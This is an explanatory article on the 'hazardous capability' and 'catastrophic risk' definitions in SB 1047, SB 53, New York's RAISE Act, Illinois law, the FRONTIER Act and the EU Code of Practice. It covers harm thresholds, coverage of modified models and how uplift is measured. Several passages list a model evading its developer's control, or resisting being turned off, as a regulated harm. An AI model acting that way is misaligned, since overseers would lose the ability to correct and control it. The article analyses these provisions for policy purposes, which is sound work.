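# The "hazardous capability" standard in frontier AI regulation: its wording, its reach over modified models, and how it can be tested

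## The hazardous capability standard and its origin in SB 1047

In artificial intelligence (AI) regulation, a hazardous capability is a model's ability to enable harm on the scale of a mass-casualty weapon attack or a cyberattack costing half a billion dollars. The term comes from Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024. Legislators dropped the term before the final vote, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on "catastrophic risk" that cover much of the same subject matter, and members of Congress have proposed federal ones. The 2024 definition is still a convenient place to start because a single subdivision of the bill specified which harms count, how large they must be, how much difference the model must make, and whether an ability counts if it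 appears only after someone has altered the model.

### Weights, compute and modification

The behaviour of a modern AI model depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. During training, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers using large amounts of data until the model's outputs improve. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), as amended on 5 June 2024, defines a weight as a "numerical parameter established through training" that helps determine how an input affects the output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

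Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, on whole or decimal numbers, used to train a model. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations. The most advanced models of June 2024 had used roughly a tenth of that, according to an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Later laws call a general-purpose model above the same threshold a "frontier model". SB 1047 used the near-equivalent term "covered model".

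A model can change after its developer finishes training it. Fine-tuning adjusts the finished weights by training on new data, and takes far less compute than the original training. Post-training modification is a broader category, which in the June text covers any change to a finished model's capabilities, including more training, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and combination with other software. Giving a chatbot the ability to run programs on a computer is a post-training modification even though its weights don't change. Under the bill, the result was a derivative model, which still counted as a version of the original as long as the added training stayed within a limit.

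How much of this the developer controls depends on how it releases the model. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, so they can watch for misuse and withdraw access. Others publish the weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, fine-tune it and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Users can also remove any safeguards that the developer trained into the model.

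Capability, harm and risk are distinct, though easily confused in ordinary speech. A capability is something a model could do, or help a person do, if somebody tried. A harm is an actual event, such as deaths or the failure of a power grid. Risk is the chance that the harm will happen, weighted by its severity. It depends on the model and also on who has access, what safeguards are in place and how well the target can defend itself. A model on a disconnected computer in a locked room keeps all its capabilities but poses little risk. The distinction matters to legislators because testers can look for a capability before release, whereas estimating risk requires forecasting how people will behave, and a harm can be observed only when it is too late to prevent.

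### The definition and its four parts

The June text defines "hazardous capability" in subdivision (n) of section 22602, which contains the bill's definitions. Paragraph (1) defines it as the capability of a covered model "to be used to enable" any of the harms listed in subparagraphs (A) to (D) in a way that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model. Paragraph (2) deals with modified models.

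Subparagraph (A) of the list covers the creation or use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Subparagraph (B) covers cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and (C) covers autonomous conduct by a model that would be a crime if a human did it with the necessary mental state. Subparagraph (D) is a general entry for other "grave threats to public safety and security".

These entries also set how severe the harm must be. The weapon must cause "mass casualties", which the bill did not quantify. The cyberattacks and the autonomous crimes must each do at least $500 million of damage, a figure that paragraph (3) indexed to inflation from 2026. Harms under the general entry must be "of comparable severity" to the others.

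The comparison comes in the opening words of paragraph (1), before the list, so it applies to every entry. A model had a hazardous capability only if causing the harm would be significantly harder without it. The June amendment slightly changed the baseline for this comparison, from February's world without access to a covered model to one where the only covered models available were those with a "limited duty exemption", the bill's term for a release from most of its duties. Help that an exempt model could already give thus became part of the baseline. The change also made the drafting circular, since a model earned its exemption by having no hazardous capability.

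After paragraph (1) narrowed the standard, paragraph (2) widened it to include capabilities that "would not manifest but for" fine-tuning and post-training modifications by "third-party experts intending to demonstrate those abilities". The standard therefore applied to the modified model that skilled outsiders could produce, which might behave very differently from the one the developer sold.

A model that helped a swindler take a million dollars would fall outside the bill's definition because the loss is too small. So would a model that repeated a fact about a dangerous substance found in any library, because the fact is just as easy to find without the model. But a model that refused every dangerous request would still have a hazardous capability if outside experts could train the refusals away and found that it then gave decisive help towards a mass-casualty weapon.

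### What the definition was for

SB 1047 sorted models twice, first by compute. Under the June text, a model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. These measures are convenient because a developer knows them, at least roughly, before training begins, but they are crude. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a critical harm, and that models at 10^26 "may end up being completely harmless".

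The bill's second sorting of models was by capability, which is why it defined "hazardous capability". As introduced on 7 February 2024, it required every developer of a covered model to consider whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, that first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required the developer to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer also had to allow for "a reasonable margin for safety" and for post-training modifications. A developer that made the determination was exempt from most of the bill's duties for that model. A marked-up draft from April, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), renamed the determination a "limited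 duty exemption" and made seeking it optional.

A developer could claim the exemption at two points. Before training, it could do so by comparing the planned model with another model. Under the June text, the planned model qualified if its general capability would be no greater than that of an exempt model, or of a model below the compute threshold that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". The developer then had to certify the basis for its claim, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division.

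A developer that could not make such an argument could still train the model if it first secured the weights against theft, built in a way to shut the model down, and wrote a safety and security protocol naming the tests it would run. It could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After training, it had to test the finished model. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), it could then make the safety determination if the results were good. If the results were bad or it made no determination, it had to add further safeguards before release, submit annual certifications, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

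This arrangement put the burden of proof on the developer. The duties applied until the developer could give good grounds for thinking the model was not dangerous, and the government did not first have to establish that it was. Each part of the definition therefore affected how hard the exemption was to get. The clause on modified models made it harder, since the developer had to account for versions of the model that did not yet exist, while the comparison with the baseline made it easier.

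The June amendments eased the standard of proof by requiring a developer to "provide reasonable assurance" that a model had no hazardous capability, rather than to exclude the possibility of one. *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, published at the time by the legislative tracking firm MultiState, describes this change. Under a new definition, reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. A developer that made a good-faith mistake in a claim made before training stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other requirements.

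### From hazardous capability to critical harm

On 21 May 2024 the Senate voted 32 to 1 to pass the bill, which contained both the exemption and the term "hazardous capability". The Assembly removed both. At a hearing on 18 June, its Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered amendments that abolished the exemption and rewrote the bill around "critical harm".

The committee gave two reasons for abolishing the exemption. One came from an opponent of the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce, which called the exemption a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer had to judge the model before training it but could not judge it without training it. This overstated the difficulty, since the bill also let a developer train a model under safeguards without an exemption and claim one after testing. But the objection holds for claims made before training. A developer could not make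 such a claim for a model meant to surpass all its predecessors, and the bill was mainly about those models.

The committee also objected to the exemption on principle. SB 1047 rested on the idea that models above a certain compute threshold are inherently risky, so exempting some of them entirely made little sense. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the committee's acknowledgement, in the same analysis, that models at the threshold might turn out harmless. Without the exemption, compute and cost alone determined which developers had duties, and a developer with convincing evidence that its large model was harmless would still have had to carry out the full programme.

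The change of vocabulary looks smaller. "Critical harm" had been in the bill from the start, but its definition only referred to the list under "hazardous capability", and the committee wanted to replace the two terms with one. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the final text sent to the governor, supports this reading. It defines neither "hazardous capability" nor "limited duty exemption", and the four parts of the old standard appear elsewhere in it.

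| Part of the standard | Text of 5 June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| List of harms | Under "hazardous capability", section 22602(n)(1)(A)–(D) | Under "critical harm", section 22602(g)(1)(A)–(D) |
| Size of the harm | Mass casualties for weapons; $500 million for cyberattacks and for autonomous crime | Mass casualties for weapons; mass casualties or $500 million for the other two |
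| Comparison with a world without the model | Harm "significantly more difficult to cause" without it, (n)(1) | Harm "caused or materially enabled" by the model, (g)(1), leaving out harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, (g)(2)(A) |
| Modified models | Abilities that appear only after expert modification count, (n)(2) | Harms from derivatives count, (g)(1); the testing procedure must assess post-training modifications, section 22603(a)(3)(D) |

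The final bill dropped the term "hazardous capability" but still required developers to assess, before release, whether a model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". Finding that a model lacked this capability no longer exempted its developer from any of the bill's requirements. The final text instead prohibited release if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. The June text had already applied a similar risk test to developers without an exemption.

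The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024 with 48 votes in favour, according to the bill-tracking service FastDemocracy (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024), and the Senate approved the amended version the next day. The governor vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected, among other things, that the bill selected models by cost and size when smaller ones might be as dangerous. The limited duty exemption would not have met that objection, because it could only exempt large models, not extend the bill to small ones. But it was the only provision in the bill that had sorted models by what they could do.

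### The laws and bills that followed

The three state laws passed since the veto apply to developers of frontier models above the same 10^26 threshold, and their definitions of "catastrophic risk" are virtually identical, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* begins with "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to severe harm. The laws define this risk instead of a "hazardous capability", the term SB 1047 defined in early 2024.

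- 2025: California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.
- 2025: New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The state amended it in March 2026, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- 6 July 2026: Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. It goes further than the other two by requiring an independent audit every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Most of its provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.
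- 23 July 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with uniform national standards meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, an original cosponsor, has since put forward a revised version.
- 19 November 2026: Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced the outline of what became the SAFE AI Act, in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).
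- Early December 2026: The SAFE AI Act reached the stage of a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff put forward the MONITOR Act. Neither these two nor the revised FRONTIER Act had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

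## The harms on the list and how large they must be

SB 1047 and the laws that followed it each list harmful events and set a minimum size for the harm. The list determines which kinds of ability a developer has to look for, and the minimum determines how bad the result must be before the ability counts. Legislators changed both several times between June 2024 and July 2026. The minimums are easier to compare, but the changes to the list affect more cases.

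### The four categories in June 2024

The first entry in the June text covers making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in "mass casualties". The California Legislature defined neither "weapon" nor "mass casualties", and the latter has no fixed threshold in ordinary usage. Emergency planners often apply it to any event that overwhelms local medical services, so a bus crash might qualify in a small town but not in a large city. "Casualties" usually includes the injured as well as the dead, though the Legislature did not confirm that either. A developer could read the entry as covering a chemical release that puts thirty people in hospital, or only an attack that kills thousands. The difference matters a great deal for a chemical weapon, but may not matter much for a contagious disease, because an outbreak can grow far beyond its first victims.

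The weapons entry also had no alternative threshold for financial damage. A radiological device that contaminated a city's business district but killed few people could cause billions of dollars in damage and still fall outside the entry.

The cyberattack entry required at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, from one incident or several related ones, and did not count deaths. An attack on hospital computers that killed 200 patients and caused $50 million of damage would not have met that threshold unless a court put a monetary value on the deaths.

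The bill defined critical infrastructure as "assets, systems, and networks, whether physical or virtual", whose incapacitation or destruction would have "a debilitating effect" on physical or economic security, public health or safety in California. The definition depends on the effects of losing the infrastructure and doesn't list industries. A power grid or a city's water supply would clearly qualify, and a large payroll company might qualify under "economic security". The effects had to occur in California, but the equipment could be elsewhere, so a pipeline control room in Texas would count if Californians depended on the fuel.

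Neither "cyberattack" nor "damage" was defined. Damage might mean only the cost of repairs, or it might also include ransom payments, lost sales and falling share prices. In a long blackout, businesses can lose far more from closing than the utility loses in broken equipment, so whether an attack reached $500 million could depend on what counted as damage.

The third entry, on autonomous crime, required the same amount of damage, and its condition about a human's mental state is awkward to apply to software. The conduct also had to cause bodily harm to a person, or theft of or harm to property, and the bill measured even bodily harm in dollars. It did not specify how much human direction a model could receive and still be acting "autonomously". The entry was also less clear than the one on cyberattacks about whether small losses could be added together. If a model stole $500 from each of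 a million people, the wording seems to allow the $500 million total to count, but it lacks the cyberattack entry's phrase about related incidents.

The last entry, for "other grave threats to public safety and security", could have covered some of the harms missing from the list, plausibly including the contaminated business district and the hospital attack. But a threat had to be "of comparable severity" to the other three, one of which had no number, so the comparison was only as precise as the term "mass casualties". The entry also didn't specify the kind of threat. A stock market crash, interference in an election and a model that resisted attempts to turn it off might all have qualified.

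An open category suits a general duty of care better than it suits the limited duty exemption. Courts often apply a general duty of care to dangers that no legislator foresaw, and a closed list would let a developer ignore a new danger it had found in its own model. But the exemption required the developer to give reasonable assurance that a hazardous capability was absent, and no set of tests can provide that assurance for a harm nobody has named.

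### What the final text of SB 1047 changed

The California Legislature kept all four categories in the final text of August 2024 and closed one gap by letting cyberattacks and autonomous crime qualify if they caused either mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The weapons category still required mass casualties, with no monetary alternative, and the text still did not define "mass casualties".

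Other changes narrowed the list. Under the June text, a model could meet the cyberattack entry by making an attack significantly easier in any way. The final text required the model to conduct the attack or provide "precise instructions" for it. A model that explained networks to a hacker, or found a flaw but left the hacker to work out how to use it, might not meet that requirement.

In the entry on autonomous crime, "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" replaced "autonomously", which gave courts slightly more guidance. "Great bodily injury" or death replaced bodily harm. The conduct had to be a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or the solicitation or aiding of such a crime. In the last entry, "grave threats" became "grave harms", which matched the bill's new central term, "critical harm".

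### "Dangerous capability" and its merger into "catastrophic risk"

Senator Wiener's next bill, SB 53, at first separated the ability from the size of the harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, sets out the bill's definition of a "dangerous capability". It meant the capacity of a model to do any of the following:

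- give someone expert-level help with making or releasing a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon;
- conduct or assist in a cyberattack;
- commit, with limited human intervention, what would be extortion, theft or a serious or violent felony if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The list set no minimum size for these harms. A second term, "catastrophic risk", set one. It meant a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 100 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The harm had to arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" involving a dangerous capability.

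This structure was easier to test than "hazardous capability", which had combined the ability and the damage in one definition. A tester can find out whether a model is able to assist in a cyberattack, but finding out whether it can enable a $500 million cyberattack also requires assumptions about the victim, its defences and its recovery time. The July draft left those assumptions to the risk assessment. Its weakness was that almost any model that writes competent code can assist in a cyberattack when no minimum is set, so the term was selective only in combination with the threshold of 100 people or $1 billion.

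By September, legislators had dropped the separate term. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on September 11, lists "the collapsing of the definition" into that of catastrophic risk among the changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also changed the substance of the entries. They removed the words "or assist in" from the cyberattack entry and combined it with the one on autonomous crime, so that a cyberattack counted only if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". They replaced the serious and violent felonies with murder and assault. They also cut "scheme, or course of conduct", leaving only the single incident.

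The amendments mostly narrowed the bill, but they widened the definition in one respect by lowering the threshold for people harmed from more than 100 to more than 50. The committee's synopsis describes the new threshold as 50 deaths, but the definition also includes serious injuries.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), enacted as SB 53, applies the same minimum to every entry: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. This removes the gaps in SB 1047, since the contaminated business district now qualifies because of its cost, and the threshold of 50 people replaces "mass casualties."

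The Act defines property as "tangible or intangible property" and excludes any loss in the value of equity (shares in a company). The exclusion matters because share prices react to news. If shares in a $200 billion company fall by 1 per cent after an embarrassing incident, its owners lose $2 billion on paper, though nothing has been destroyed or stolen. The definition is less clear about lost income. A factory that closes for a week because of a power cut loses sales, but it may not lose property.

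SB 53 kept evasion of control, which the July draft had introduced, as a separate entry in its list of harms. SB 1047's list had no equivalent, so a model that evaded its operator's control and caused a disaster would have been covered only if its conduct resembled a crime or fit the open-ended category. Under SB 53, evasion qualifies by itself if the possible harm is large enough.

The Act drops the open-ended category and has no quick way to add a harm to the list. California's Department of Technology must review several definitions every year and recommend changes to the Legislature. These include "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk". SB 1047 would have adjusted its figures for inflation, but the Act does not adjust its $1 billion threshold, which will slowly fall in real terms. At 3 per cent inflation a year, $1 billion would be worth about $740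 million in today's money after ten years.

### New York, Illinois and the federal bill

New York legislators had meanwhile passed a definition closer to SB 1047's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first version of the RAISE Act, kept the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages. Its list had only two entries, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for crimes that a model commits with no meaningful human intervention. A cyberattack could count as such a crime but had no separate entry.

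Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025 (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025), but she had already negotiated its replacement. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, and the sponsor agreed to a compromise that used much of California's wording. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amendment of March 2026, repealed the first version and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its threshold of more than 50 people and its exclusion of equity.

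The Illinois General Assembly also adopted California's definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the Illinois list includes fraud, but the statute mentions only "theft by false pretense", which is narrower.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act), as proposed in July 2026, repeats the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, the single-incident requirement and the exclusion of equity. But it adds a "cyber weapon" to the list of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The weapons entry applies to help that a model gives a person, so the addition brings back some of the human-directed cyberattacks that SB 53 left out. The bill does not define "cyber weapon".

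The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four systemic risks but sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss for any of them. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The four risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and must also look for systemic risks beyond these four.

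| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, New York (as amended) and Illinois | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | EU Code of Practice, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | "Mass casualties", for weapons only | "Mass casualties", for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous crime | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | No figure |
| Financial damage | $500 million, for cyberattacks and autonomous crime | $500 million, for cyberattacks and autonomous crime | More than $1 billion, for every entry | More than $1 billion, for every entry | No figure |
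| Loss of equity value | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Excluded | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Several incidents together | Yes, for cyberattacks | Yes, for cyberattacks | No, single incident | No, single incident | No rule |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Creation or use | Creation or use | Expert-level help with creation or release | Help that is not publicly available, with development or release | Attacks and accidents |
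| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, enabled by the model in any way | On critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | On any target, without meaningful human oversight | As in the states, plus help with a "cyber weapon" | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks |
| Autonomous crime | Any Penal Code offence causing bodily harm, theft or harm to property | Offences requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Murder, assault, extortion and theft | Murder, assault, extortion and theft | No separate entry |
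| Evasion of control | Not listed | Not listed | Listed | Listed | Listed, as loss of control |
| Anything else | Other grave threats of comparable severity | Other grave harms of comparable severity | Nothing | Nothing | Harmful manipulation, and other risks the developer identifies |

SB 53 no longer mentions critical infrastructure, so a cyberattack on a bank, a retailer or a software company can count, whether or not California depends on the company. But the attack counts only if the model carries it out more or less alone, so the wording no longer covers most of the ways people use models in cyberattacks.

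The change to a single incident may also exclude many cases. Suppose a criminal group uses a model to extort money from forty hospitals over three months, costing each hospital $30 million, or $1.2 billion in total. The June text covered "multiple related incidents", and the July draft of SB 53 covered a scheme or course of conduct. Under the enacted law, coverage depends on whether forty attacks by one group count as one "incident", a word the Act does not define.

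### An attack on a power grid

An example shows how these differences combine. A person with some technical skill wants to black out part of California and uses a frontier model to study the utility's systems, find weak points and write software. The person reads the results and decides each next step. All the texts cover harm that might happen, so the question is whether a developer assessing the model before release would have to consider such an attack.

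The June text can cover an attack on a power grid that could do $700 million of damage without badly hurting anyone, because a power grid is critical infrastructure and the damage exceeds $500 million. This holds even if a human directs the attack, because the bill covered a model's capability "to be used to enable" harm, but the model would still have to make the attack significantly easier. The final text of SB 1047 can also cover the attack if the model provides precise instructions for it or conducts it.

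SB 53 does not cover it, because $700 million is below the law's minimum. The same is true in New York and Illinois, and under the FRONTIER Act.

If the attack could cause $2 billion in damage, it passes every threshold in the American texts, but SB 53 does not cover it and would not even if the damage were greater. The cyberattack entry requires conduct with no meaningful human oversight, and here a person supervises every step. The other entries do not apply either, because the model has not helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and has not evaded anyone's control. The July draft would have covered the attack through the words "or assist in".

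Now suppose the same person gives the model the goal and leaves it to work unattended for a week. SB 53 then applies, although the blackout and the person's intention are identical. One argument could justify the difference: ordinary criminal law can deal with a human who directs an attack, while a model acting alone is a newer problem. But SB 53 does not follow that argument for weapons, where it counts help given to a human. It is hard to see why it should count expert help with a nerve agent but not expert help with a blackout.

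The FRONTIER Act's wording may cover the $2 billion supervised attack. If the person used the model to write destructive software, a court could find that the software was a cyber weapon and that the model assisted in developing it. The Act also requires that the model's help not be publicly available. An attack using stolen passwords and ordinary remote-access programs would fit the wording less well, since it might not involve a weapon in the normal sense.

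The $2 billion may not all count toward the threshold. If $300 million of it is ruined equipment and spoiled goods, and the other $1.7 billion is lost business, the attack may fall short of $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. An economist's estimate of a blackout's cost is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether the blackout meets the threshold.

### How high the bar should be

The nature of these harms gives no reason to choose 50 people over 100, or $1 billion over $500 million. The dollar amount implied to be equivalent to one victim also varies between thresholds. It is $10 million if the threshold is 100 people or $1 billion, and $20 million if it is 50 people or $1 billion.

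The change from $500 million to $1 billion probably has little effect on which models count. The damage from a cyberattack depends on the size of the victim, how long it takes to recover and when the attack succeeds. A model that can help someone cause a $500 million blackout can very likely help with a $1 billion one, against a larger utility or in a colder week. No test of a model's capabilities is fine enough to separate the two. Similarly, a model that gives real help towards a biological weapon that could kill 51 people gives much the same help towards one that could kill 101.

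A much higher threshold would make a real difference. For someone who supports regulation mainly to prevent millions of deaths or a permanent loss of human control over AI, a $500 million cyberattack is serious but a much smaller harm. Large companies and governments recover from losses of that size. The duties in SB 1047 would also have burdened open-weight models most, since a finding of hazardous capability would in practice have prevented a developer from publishing the weights. If regulators and companies had interpreted the standard cautiously, as they tend to, the restriction would have applied to models well below the stated threshold.

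On this view, the threshold should be set where a model substantially raises the chance of the very worst outcomes. A definition might cover a model that lets a small group of moderately skilled people kill more than a million, or one that doubles what an expert hacking team can achieve. It might also cover a model that doubles the speed of AI research, since that could bring more dangerous models sooner. Except for the million deaths, these measures describe abilities rather than damage, so they are closer to something a tester can observe. But whether a model doubles a team's output depends on the team and the task, and a developer could dispute the choice of both.

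The best reason for a lower threshold is that models may reach the higher one soon afterwards. If models that can do $500 million of damage arrive only a year before models that can do vastly more, the lower threshold restricts models for one extra year and gives companies and officials that year to prepare. If the gap is ten years, the same threshold restricts many useful models for little benefit. The right number therefore depends on a forecast of AI progress as much as on a judgement about which harms are intolerable. Nobody can place either threshold exactly, which is another reason to choose a somewhat lower number.

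The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the same dilemma to legislators in July 2025 by quoting an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. That review, the International AI Safety Report, accepted that early measures based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". It also warned that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or make it impossible to reduce the risk if capabilities rose suddenly. The committee noted that Newsom had agreed, in his veto of SB 1047, that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected to acting without an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing.

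SB 53 partly avoids the choice by using lower thresholds for other purposes. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which includes a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury to even one person. The FRONTIER Act's version includes a loss of control even if nobody is injured. Officials could therefore learn from small events even though the definition of catastrophic risk covers only large ones. Both laws' lists of incidents cover human-directed misuse less well. If someone planned a cyberattack with a model's help and it harmed five people, it would not be on either list unless it also involved tampering with the model or a loss of control.

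All these thresholds specify the size of the harm but leave its probability vague. Under SB 53, a risk must be "foreseeable and material", which could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand. The FRONTIER Act tries to combine size and probability in its definition of acceptable risk mitigation, which requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of "the probability and magnitude" of both.

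This standard is more complete than a damage figure, but it could also be more permissive. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year and creates a 1 per cent annual chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, a fifth of the benefits, so the model passes a simple comparison of averages. Many people would still refuse that risk, particularly if the benefits went to the developer and its customers while the losses fell on everyone. The bill's definition gives no extra weight to extreme outcomes and provides no method for weighing deaths against revenue.

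## How much of the harm must be due to the model

SB 1047 counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. By the same reasoning, a search engine, a map and a word processor are not hazardous even if someone uses them to plan an attack, because the attack would be about as easy without them. The drafters had to define what the world would look like without a covered model, and they revised that definition once. Later laws use different wording, which calls for different kinds of evidence.

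### Without which models?

The text of February 2024 used a comparison with a world that lacks all covered models, not only the one under assessment. If the comparison removed only that one, two companies that released equally dangerous models in the same month could each truthfully argue that removing its own model would change nothing, since an attacker would use the other company's. Neither model would then count as hazardous.

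Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who analyzed the bill in detail that spring, agreed that the law had to be able to hold at least one of the two companies responsible. But he also thought the standard could reach too far, because covered models might come to speed up nearly all office work. A criminal group that used one to translate letters and keep its accounts would find its plans harder to carry out without it, even if the model gave no help specific to the crime. He suggested a comparison with a world that lacked only the unsafe covered models. Another critic wanted developers to answer for the marginal effect of their own model, which is close to the comparison under which neither company would be responsible.

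The June amendment to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) resembled Mowshowitz's suggestion because it left exempt models in the comparison world. A large but harmless translation model would qualify for an exemption, so the criminal group could still use it in that world, and the translation model's help would not make any other model hazardous.

An assessor could avoid this circularity by taking the models in order of release. The assessor would first compare the earliest covered model with a baseline of the internet, ordinary software and smaller AI models. If that model qualifies for an exemption, it joins the baseline for the next comparison. This method gives a definite answer for each model, but every exemption makes it easier for the next model to qualify.

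To claim the exemption under this clause, a developer needed evidence about the situation both with and without its model. It also had an interest in finding that the internet and smaller models were already helpful, because the more they helped, the less its own model added.

### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

"Difficult" can refer to cost, time, skill or the chance of failure. One way to reduce these to a single number is to fix the person, the budget and the time allowed, and estimate how likely that person is to succeed. Uplift is the improvement due to the model. If p₁ is the chance of success with the model and p₀ the chance without it, there are two common ways to express the improvement:

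- the difference, p₁ − p₀;
- the ratio, p₁ / p₀.

In an invented example, a person with a little laboratory training has a 2 per cent chance of completing a weapon within a year using books and the internet, and a 6 per cent chance with the model's help as well. The model adds 4 percentage points to the chance of success, which triples it. A legislator will probably call the effect significant if told that the chance triples, but may not if told that the attempt still fails 94 times in 100, down from 98.

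Now suppose, again with invented figures, that another model raises a well-equipped team's chance from 50 to 60 per cent. The difference is 10 points and the ratio is only 1.2. The team's model is more dangerous than the novice's if we compare differences, but less dangerous if we compare ratios. A chance that starts at 50 per cent can at most double, so a rule that required a tripling would never apply to the team, however much the model helped it.

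The difference, multiplied by the number of attempts, gives the expected number of extra successes. If 100 such novices tried, the model would raise the expected successes from two to six. The ratio gives the share of successes due to the model, assuming that the model never causes an attempt to fail that would have worked. With a ratio of 3, two out of every three successful attacks would have failed without the model. With a ratio of 1.2, the share is one in six. Some American courts have used the ratio in cases about toxic chemicals. They ask whether exposure more than doubled the risk of an illness, because only then is any one case more likely than not to be due to the chemical. The novice's model would meet that test, but the team's would not.

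Neither measure captures a change in how many people try. If the model's existence led another 50 novices to try, the expected number of successes would rise to nine, even though the uplift for each person stayed the same.

SB 1047 did not specify a measure, and the word "significantly" doesn't imply one. The word also has a meaning in statistics that could mislead a court. Statisticians call a result significant if chance alone would rarely produce it, however small the effect is. A large enough trial could find a statistically significant rise from 2 per cent to 2.1 per cent. The Legislature presumably had the size of the effect in mind, but it didn't say how large the effect had to be.

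### The phrases in later laws

The final text of SB 1047 dropped the explicit comparison with a world without the model and referred instead to harm "caused or materially enabled" by the model. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, took "materially" to require a contribution without which the outcome would probably have been different. On his reading, the bill still required that comparison.

SB 53 has two tests. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI legislation, the developer's activities must "materially contribute" to the deaths or damage. In the entry on weapons, the model must also provide "expert-level assistance". The Act does not define either phrase.

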